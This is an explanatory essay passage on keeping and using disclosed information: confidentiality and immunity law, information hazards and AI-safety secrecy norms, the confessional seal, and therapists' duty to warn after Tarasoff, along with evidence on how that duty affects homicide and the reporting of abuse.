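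Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who first meets with a possible client may not use what that person reveals against them, even if the person never hires the lawyer. If the information could do serious harm, the lawyer usually can't represent the other side in the same dispute. A husband who is planning a divorce could therefore consult every good divorce lawyer in town and leave his wife with none of them. The association's commentary on the rule now denies this protection to anyone who contacts a lawyer in order to disqualify that lawyer. Film studios often take a simpler precaution and return unsolicited scripts unread, so that the writers can't later accuse them of stealing an idea.

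### The duty of confidence

English law can impose a duty of confidence on a hearer who has promised nothing. In *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), a dispute over the design of a moped engine, the judge Robert Megarry said that a claimant normally has to show that the information was confidential, that the speaker gave it in circumstances that created an obligation, and that the hearer used it without permission, to the speaker's detriment. This duty is wider than a promise of confidentiality, because it forbids the hearer to misuse the information as well as to pass it on.

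The circumstances create an obligation if a reasonable person in the hearer's position would have realised that the speaker was talking in confidence. Megarry thought that a hearer who received commercially valuable information in a businesslike way, for a shared purpose such as a joint venture, would find it hard to deny the obligation. He also said that no obligation could arise if the speaker blurted the secret out in public. Someone who receives a secret innocently may come under the obligation if later warned that it was confidential, but the warning cannot undo what they did before.

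In the debate between Samin and Habryka, the law supports Samin's view that working together can create a duty before anyone mentions one. It also supports Habryka's view that a speaker cannot create one merely by wishing for it, because the test is what the hearer should have realised. Courts allow exceptions in the public interest, which matter most when the secret is a plan to hurt someone or an idea that is dangerous to spread.

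*Seager v Copydex* (1967) supports Habryka's worry that people cannot keep information out of their plans. Seager, an inventor, told Copydex's staff about a second design during talks over a carpet grip he had patented. After the talks failed, Copydex developed a grip that closely resembled the second design and gave it a name Seager had suggested. The Court of Appeal accepted that Copydex honestly believed the idea was its own, but decided that its staff must have used Seager's information unconsciously. It ordered the company to pay for the information instead of forbidding it to make the grip. Money is a sensible remedy when a hearer breaks a promise by accident, because it compensates the speaker without requiring the hearer to unlearn anything.

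### Testimony that prosecutors may not use

American criminal law comes closest to the condition in *planecrash*. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. Prosecutors who need a witness's testimony about somebody else can still get a court to order it, but they must offer the witness immunity in return. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to testify under such an order argued that the immunity was too weak. It stopped prosecutors from using their testimony, or any evidence it led to, but the government could still prosecute them for the crimes they might describe.

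The Supreme Court decided by five votes to two that this was enough. It reasoned that a ban on both direct and indirect use leaves witnesses in substantially the same position as if they had stayed silent. The ban on indirect use is essential. Without it, if a witness admitted to hiding a gun under a bridge, the prosecutor would give up very little by not quoting the admission, because the police could still go and fetch the gun.

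The Court also required the government, if it later prosecutes the witness, to prove that all its evidence came from legitimate sources independent of the testimony. This rule matters because a witness can't trace how information moved around a prosecutor's office. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, doubted that the rule would be enough. He pointed out that an investigation may involve hundreds of employees, and that even an honest prosecutor can't be certain that none of them used the testimony.

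*United States v. North* (1990) shows how hard the burden can be to meet. As a member of the National Security Council staff, Oliver North had helped run secret arms sales to Iran and send some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress granted him immunity of this kind, and in July 1987 he testified for six days on national television. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the affair, was preparing to prosecute him. Walsh's team sealed the evidence it already had, to prove that it had not come from the testimony, and the prosecutors tried to avoid hearing anything North said. In 1989 a jury convicted North on three counts.

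A federal appeals court set the convictions aside the following year, partly because of the testimony. The prosecutors had avoided it, but many of their witnesses had heard or read it. The court held that the government would be using North's testimony if that testimony had refreshed a witness's memory or shaped what the witness said. It told the trial judge to check the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. In 1991 one of the main witnesses, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, told the judge that North's testimony had influenced his own. Walsh then dropped the case.

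North's immunity did not include freedom from prosecution, but he got that freedom in the end because so many people had heard his testimony. The government may have had plenty of independent evidence, but neither it nor, probably, the witnesses themselves could separate that evidence from what the witnesses had picked up from television.

The case suggests two precautions for a hearer who wants to be able to show that they kept a promise not to use information. The first is to let as few people as possible hear it. If the owner tells his head chef about the cook's plans, he will later have to account for the chef's decisions as well as his own. The second is to write down what they already know and intend before the conversation, as Walsh did with his evidence. If the owner has a dated note from December saying that he means to hire a second cook in March, his March advertisement is much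 easier to defend.

The owner could also choose a promise that is easier to check. Some American states give witnesses full immunity from prosecution for the matter they testify about. The state gives up more than if it promised only not to use their testimony, but a breach is obvious. The owner could similarly guarantee the cook her job until the end of April, whatever his reasons for wanting her gone. He would have to keep her even if trade collapsed in February, but if he sacked her early, she could show that he had broken his promise without proving why.

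## When the idea or plan disclosed is itself dangerous

The owner can promise not to use the cook's plans against her because nobody will get hurt if she opens a rival restaurant. He should be slower to promise this to a waiter who has discovered that a bent fork opens the back door, or to one who plans to empty the till on Saturday. The fork trick becomes more dangerous as more people learn it, so the first waiter needs an owner who won't pass it on. The theft will happen unless someone acts, so the owner will want to stop it, and the second waiter may regret telling him.

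### Ideas that do harm by spreading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of his examples involve details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others involve only a general idea, such as the possibility of a fission bomb, which might be all that physicists with the right training need to hear.

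Drawing attention to published information can also do harm. A person who wants to hurt others has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best, so a public discussion of a country's weakest defences helps them choose. The fork example is similar, because burglars own forks but few would think of trying one on the door.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an enemy who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

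Knowing a dangerous idea can also put a person at risk, which Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard". If a burglar comes through the back door, the waiter who reported the fork will be an obvious suspect.

### A rule for hearers who doubt the danger

Someone who discovers a dangerous idea often needs advice about it, and the most useful advice may come from a person who isn't worried. But that person is also more likely to repeat the idea. Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for this situation in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*.

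Ruthenis was writing for AI safety researchers who worry about insights that would help others build powerful AI sooner. Such an insight is harmless to the person who learns it but may be dangerous once many people know it. These researchers disagree sharply about where the danger lies, so an idea that frightens one may seem trivial or absurd to another.

Suppose a researcher, Alice, has an idea of this sort. She puts the value of advice on it at 5 and the harm from a leak at 100, so she will ask a colleague only if the chance of a leak is below 5%. A colleague who shares her fears might have a 1% chance of leaking the idea, while a sceptical one might have a 20% chance, because he sees no harm in mentioning it over lunch or publishing an article about why it doesn't matter. So Alice asks only the people who already agree with her, who are the least likely to notice if she is wrong.

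Ruthenis argues that if everyone repeats whatever they personally consider harmless, either dangerous ideas will leak, because most people won't recognise the danger, or researchers will stop talking to anyone outside their own group. Ruthenis therefore wants people to keep an idea to themselves if the person who told them thinks it is dangerous, even if they disagree.

The rule needs a limit, because otherwise a stranger could forbid you ever to mention birds again by telling you that they are a dangerous idea. Ruthenis's limit is that you may talk about an idea if you already knew it or later discover it for yourself. The discussion under the post produced a more exact version, which says that if someone who thinks X is dangerous tells you X, you must not tell anyone else until the time you would have learned it without them.

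For example, suppose Alice tells her colleague Bob the idea in January, when he would otherwise have read about it in June. He has to keep quiet until June and can then say what he likes. If he already knew the idea in December, he can talk about it from the start, because Alice has told him nothing new. If he would never have come across it, he has to keep quiet for good. This lets Alice ask Bob for advice even though he thinks her fears are silly, because telling him won't make him spread the idea any sooner.

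Bob gives up very little, since he can still say everything he could have said if Alice had never spoken to him. This also makes the rule hard to abuse, because a rival who tells Bob something to silence him can keep him quiet about it only until he would have learned it anyway.

Ruthenis's rule can't keep an idea secret when several people are about to discover it. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about any evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Joliot-Curie's team made its own measurements and published them. The rule would have allowed this, because the team did not get its results from Szilard.

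### What the rule leaves open

Ruthenis says a hearer who follows the rule is only "mostly" safe to tell. Bob might use Alice's idea in his own work without mentioning it to anyone, for instance to build a more powerful AI system. Only a promise not to use the idea would prevent that, and such promises are much harder to keep.

Hearing the idea might also lead Bob to research in which he rediscovers it. He would then think he had found it independently and feel free to publish, much as Copydex's staff thought they had invented Seager's carpet grip. Even if he doesn't make this mistake, Bob has to guess when he would otherwise have learned of the idea, and if he wants to talk about it, he will be tempted to guess an early date.

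One commenter objected that the rule is just the normal way to treat any secret. Ruthenis mostly agreed, but thought people might not see a dangerous idea as a normal secret. When a friend tells you something embarrassing, you keep it private because your friend minds, even if you wouldn't be embarrassed. But whether an idea is dangerous is a question of fact, so a listener who is sure it's harmless may feel entitled to ignore the speaker's wishes. The listener may also think national policy or the fate of the world matters more than a friend's feelings.

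Another commenter feared that the rule would give everybody a veto. If Alice described her research to Bob and a third researcher thought it dangerous, Bob would have to keep quiet. Ruthenis replied that only Alice's opinion counts, because she is the one who told Bob. The commenter was happy with the rule on that reading.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes the opposite view. It argues that people can't keep a shared secret forever and that nothing is very dangerous once everybody knows how it works, so a secret that only some people know gives them power without making anybody safer. It concludes that anyone who learns of a dangerous idea, and believes that somebody else knows it too, should warn the government and then tell everyone.

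This works for the fork, because the owner will fit a better lock. It works less well for a pathogen that takes a month to make when a vaccine takes a year. In that case, keeping the secret for even a year is worthwhile. A commenter on the post argued more modestly for telling the authorities first, because one person usually can't tell whether anything could be done to limit the harm.

The post also points out that someone who believes in telling everyone has a good reason to hide this belief in a community that values secrecy. Alice therefore can't assume that a colleague will follow Ruthenis's rule just because he has never spoken against it.

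### One company's written policy

A company has to protect secrets that many people know. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on discoveries that could speed up the development of powerful AI. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that none of them leaks. That chance falls to 21% if each person's reliability is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

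The policy therefore divided projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list could discuss a secret project, and named groups could discuss a private one. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and the company's coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, had to agree unless he could justify refusing. To make a private project public, its members had to agree unanimously and win the support of a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

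Conjecture applied these rules only to discoveries that might make AI more capable, and explicitly excluded information that might damage its own reputation. Without that limit, a manager could call any bad news dangerous and forbid staff to discuss it.

The company said it would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked a secret on purpose. It promised to be lenient about mistakes so that employees would report them quickly. It also promised not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared something particularly egregious. The company recognised that secrecy can be lonely and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, so two staff members volunteered as confidants.

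The weak point is that the coordinator hears about a leak and also decides whether it was deliberate. An employee who confesses to a careless remark at a party has to trust the person who can dismiss them for it. Everyone else who knows the secret can see what he decides, so he has a reputation to protect, and a colleague takes over if he is under suspicion himself. But it would be safer to report the remark to someone who could help contain the leak and had no say over punishment, as pilots do when they report to NASA.

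### When people are afraid to ask

People who work on preventing pandemics have a similar problem and less agreement about the rules. Even experienced researchers disagree about which facts about pathogens are too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers have trouble learning what not to say. Asking whether an idea is dangerous is awkward because the question usually contains the idea. The person who answers may be unable to explain a refusal without revealing more dangerous information.

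Some people in the field complain that newcomers react by sticking to a few subjects that everyone considers safe, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

Blaming people for asking about dangerous ideas can make a field both less productive and less safe. Suppose 100 newcomers each have an idea, and 5 of the ideas are dangerous. If they can ask an expert without fear, and the expert judges correctly, they can pursue the 95 harmless ideas and keep the other 5 private. If instead asking about a dangerous idea gets people a reputation for recklessness, nobody may ask. If 60 of them then drop their ideas and 40 publish without checking, the field loses about 57 harmless ideas and releases about 2 dangerous ones.

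Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. A government would want to know what sort of pandemic could justify the expense, and advocates who think the full answer is dangerous can't give it. Officials who hear only the conclusion may reasonably suspect the argument is weak.

*Consider keeping your threat models private* describes a related dilemma in AI safety. If researchers use a public forum to describe a new way AI could do harm, companies may end up training AI models on the description. Researchers could avoid this by telling only the people best placed to act, but independent researchers would then know less about the risks that the leading groups take most seriously.

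Biosecurity could adopt several remedies, including a manual of examples, a closed forum and a phone number that newcomers can text to ask whether an idea is safe to discuss. The phone number could help a great deal, provided that whoever answers has no influence over the newcomers' jobs or grants. Some of the field's silence also has more ordinary causes, such as lack of time and worries about upsetting donors, which organisations can address without first agreeing on what is dangerous.

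### Stopping a plan without punishing the speaker

Bostrom notes that information can also help people do justified harm, as when it helps the police arrest a criminal. This is difficult for a hearer because the criminal may be the person who supplied the information.

Suppose the waiter tells the owner on Thursday that he and a friend have agreed to empty the till on Saturday. The owner takes the money to the bank on Friday and changes the lock on the till. This is prevention, because these steps guard against a theft that hasn't happened yet. If the owner also gives the waiter the worst shifts for a month because the confession made him angry, that is retaliation. The bad shifts punish the waiter for telling and don't make the money safer.

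A promise not to use the information at all would forbid both, since moving the money uses what the waiter said to stop his plan. An owner who isn't willing to stand by during a theft should say so before he promises anything. He can still promise not to punish people for telling him. Clytemnestra promised Electra only that, so she could have stayed out of the house without breaking her word.

The test for penalties on the cook who left the cold room open also applies here. If a customer had overheard the two waiters and told the owner, he would still have moved the money and changed the lock. He would not have given out the bad shifts, because there would have been no confession to make him angry, so the bad shifts fail the test.

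An owner who is harsh with everybody can pass this test too easily. If he would sack any waiter he caught planning a theft, he can sack this one and say truthfully that the confession made no difference. But it should have made some difference, because a waiter who owns up on Thursday is probably less likely to steal on Saturday than one a customer overheard planning the theft, so the owner may need to do less to stop him.

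An owner who passes the test may still give the waiter a reason to keep quiet, as with the cook's fine. If the waiter still half wants the money, the prospect of the owner stopping the plan, however gently, will discourage him from speaking. It won't discourage him if he wants somebody to stop the plan, perhaps because his friend talked him into it.

Whether acting on disclosures of violent plans saves lives can depend on how many people it deters from disclosing them. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. If therapists keep everything confidential, 60 of the 100 disclose their plans, and treatment prevents 30 of those attacks. If therapists both treat these people and warn the intended victims, they can prevent 80% of the attacks they hear about. That would be 48 attacks if all 60 still talked, but only 24 if half stopped talking. Warning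 victims prevents more attacks than confidentiality only if at least 38 of the 60 still talk.

### The seal of confession

The Catholic Church requires complete confidentiality in confession. Beliefnet's *What's the Confessional Seal* (2001) quotes the church laws that forbid a priest to betray a penitent in any way, for any reason. They also forbid him to use what he hears against the penitent, even if there is no danger that anyone will find out.

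The laws also forbid people in authority to use what they hear in confession when they govern others. The head of a seminary should not normally hear his own students' confessions, so the students don't have to confess to the man who decides whether they become priests.

A priest who directly reveals a confession is automatically excommunicated, according to Catholic News Service's *Why Church law forbids violating seal of confession* (2018). Krzysztof Nykiel, a Vatican official quoted there, says that the seal has no exceptions, even to prevent an imminent evil or a serious crime, and that it still binds after the penitent's death. In a 2019 note, the Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican court for matters of conscience, tells priests to defend the seal with their blood if necessary.

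A priest who hears that a penitent means to poison the parish supper therefore can't warn the cooks. He can urge the penitent to give up the plan, and he can refuse absolution, the forgiveness people seek in confession, if the penitent doesn't repent. These may be powerful ways to persuade a believer, but they don't protect the guests if they fail.

The Church defends the seal of confession mainly on religious grounds, rather than by counting the crimes it prevents. The Apostolic Penitentiary calls the seal a testimony to Christ, who Catholics believe is the one who forgives sins in confession. People who don't share this belief may want to know whether the seal saves lives, but they have almost no evidence because nobody can record what penitents say.

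Some governments have tried to make exceptions to confidentiality. In 2025 Washington State passed a law that required priests to report child abuse even if they learned of it in confession. A federal judge blocked that part of the law, and the state later agreed not to enforce it.

### The therapist's duty after *Tarasoff*

American therapists can no longer promise as much confidentiality as priests can. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but the police let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and about two months later he killed her.

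Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California decided that a therapist whose patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would die as a result.

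The case gives some support to both sides. A warning might have saved Tarasoff, although she was in Brazil when Poddar made his threats. But the attempt to detain him seems to have ended the treatment that might have changed his mind.

Other states followed California in different ways. *The Tarasoff Rule* lists 34 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 23 by statute and 11 through court decisions. Most of the rest allow a therapist to break confidentiality but don't require it. Courts have seldom held therapists liable for failing in this duty. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appeals in such cases between 1985 and 2006, and only six verdicts for plaintiffs.

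Since 2013, California therapists have had a duty to protect potential victims but no separate duty to warn them, as *No duty to warn in California* explains. Therapists who give a warning still can't be sued, but they may choose another way to keep people safe, such as more intensive treatment. *Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat* goes further, proposing that therapists be required only to treat or commit a dangerous patient. They would not have to warn the victim or call the police unless the law required everyone else to do the same. Many patients would probably prefer extra treatment to having their therapist call their employer, though some fear a locked ward more than anything.

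Another way to protect the patient is to limit how his words can be used after the warning. Roy Lee Hayes, a postal worker, told his therapists that he would murder his supervisor, and the government prosecuted him for making threats. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), the Sixth Circuit refused to let prosecutors use what he had said in therapy. Under this approach, a therapist may warn the supervisor, but the patient keeps part of a non-use promise because his words can't help to convict him.

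### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of 10 million people, that would mean about 40 more homicides a year.

In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the study, Edwards (2011) used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare the change in each state's homicide rate after its law took effect with changes in other states over the same years. He allowed for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending and cocaine use. Laws that only permitted a warning had no clear effect.

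Several checks support the result. The estimated effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers. This makes sense because the duty applies only when a therapist can identify the likely victim. The laws had almost no link with manslaughter, which people don't plan and so can't discuss with a therapist beforehand. They didn't explain thefts or robberies either. Homicide also didn't start rising two years before the laws took effect, as it might have if states had passed them in response to a wave of killings.

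However, Edwards had no data on what happened in therapy. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts or stayed away, or therapists may have refused to treat dangerous people. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists said patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

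The estimate is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British figure that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in America and the laws affected only these people, they would have had to kill 50% more often to raise the total by 5%. That increase would be smaller if the laws also kept many other dangerous people out of treatment, but it would still be large for a rule that many patients hear about only briefly.

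Homicide rose and fell steeply during these years, partly because of crack cocaine, and no set of controls is likely to capture all the causes. Econometricians have since shown that comparing places that adopt a law at different times can mislead if the law's effect changes over the years. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with methods that correct for this. The study is a good reason to doubt that compulsory warnings save lives, but weak evidence that they cause as many deaths as Edwards estimates.

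Research on child abuse also suggests that a duty to report can silence people. The Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* describes a study by Johns Hopkins psychiatrist Fred Berlin of a Maryland clinic that treated sexual disorders. An average of 21 patients a year had admitted to child abuse they committed while in treatment. After a 1988 law required therapists to report such admissions, the number fell to zero. A year later the state also required therapists to report abuse committed before treatment, and the number of abusers who came to the clinic voluntarily fell from about seven a year to zero.

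This was only one clinic, and other studies have found that reporting laws help. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* found that Canadians who had suffered abuse or neglect as children were more likely to have had contact with child protection services if born after the first reporting law in 1965. It also notes that reports of child sexual abuse in Western Australia rose almost fourfold after the state made reporting compulsory.

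The findings are compatible because most reporting laws are aimed largely at people, such as teachers and doctors, who suspect that someone else has hurt a child. A teacher who reports a parent has much less to lose than a parent who confesses to a therapist, so the same law can lead to more reports from teachers and fewer confessions from abusers.

A duty to report can also silence victims. According to *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* (2026), adolescents in India avoid asking for counselling and sexual health services because every adult must report child sexual abuse to the authorities.

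Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, defended the duty to report but wanted the authorities to treat an abuser's decision to seek therapy as a good sign. Her proposal resembles the smaller fine for a cook who owns up. It would keep the duty to protect children while giving abusers less reason to avoid treatment.

### Threats presented as disclosures

Some people describe a dangerous plan to frighten the person they tell. John Auster, a retired New Orleans police officer, was in treatment for paranoia, anger and depression. He often threatened people during therapy, and he knew his therapists would warn those people. In September 2006 the company that managed his workers' compensation told him it would stop some of his payments. Auster told his therapist that he had stockpiled weapons and would take violent revenge on a list of people if the company went ahead. The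 therapist wrote to the company, and one employee there bought a gun and called the police.

The government charged Auster with extortion, and he argued that his words to the therapist were privileged. In *United States v. Auster* (2008), the Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because he had known that the therapist would pass the threat on. It disagreed with the Sixth Circuit, which had worried in the Hayes case that patients would speak less freely if their therapists could testify against them. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that once a therapist has warned the person a patient threatened, the possibility of testimony will hardly reduce the patient's trust any further.

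Auster's case is easier than Hayes's because Auster used the therapist to deliver a demand. Someone making a threat doesn't need a promise of safety to speak, because the threat can't work unless the target hears it.

Protecting threats would also encourage more of them. Suppose a threat has a 20% chance of getting the speaker 10 and a 30% chance of bringing a penalty of 20. On average it is worth 2 − 6 = −4, so a calculating person won't make it. If a promise of safety removes the penalty, the threat is worth 2, and the same person has a reason to make it.

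Listeners shouldn't treat every frightening statement as a threat. A patient who says he is afraid he might hurt his supervisor may be asking for help, and a therapist can act to protect the supervisor without punishing the patient for speaking up.

A disclosure that comes with a demand is not always a threat that deserves punishment. Suppose an engineer says she will go to the safety regulator unless the director closes a cracked bridge. She is entitled to do that, and closing the bridge protects the people who drive over it, so the director's promise of safety should cover her. If she offers to hide the cracks in return for a promotion, the director may discipline her for the offer, but he still has to close the bridge.
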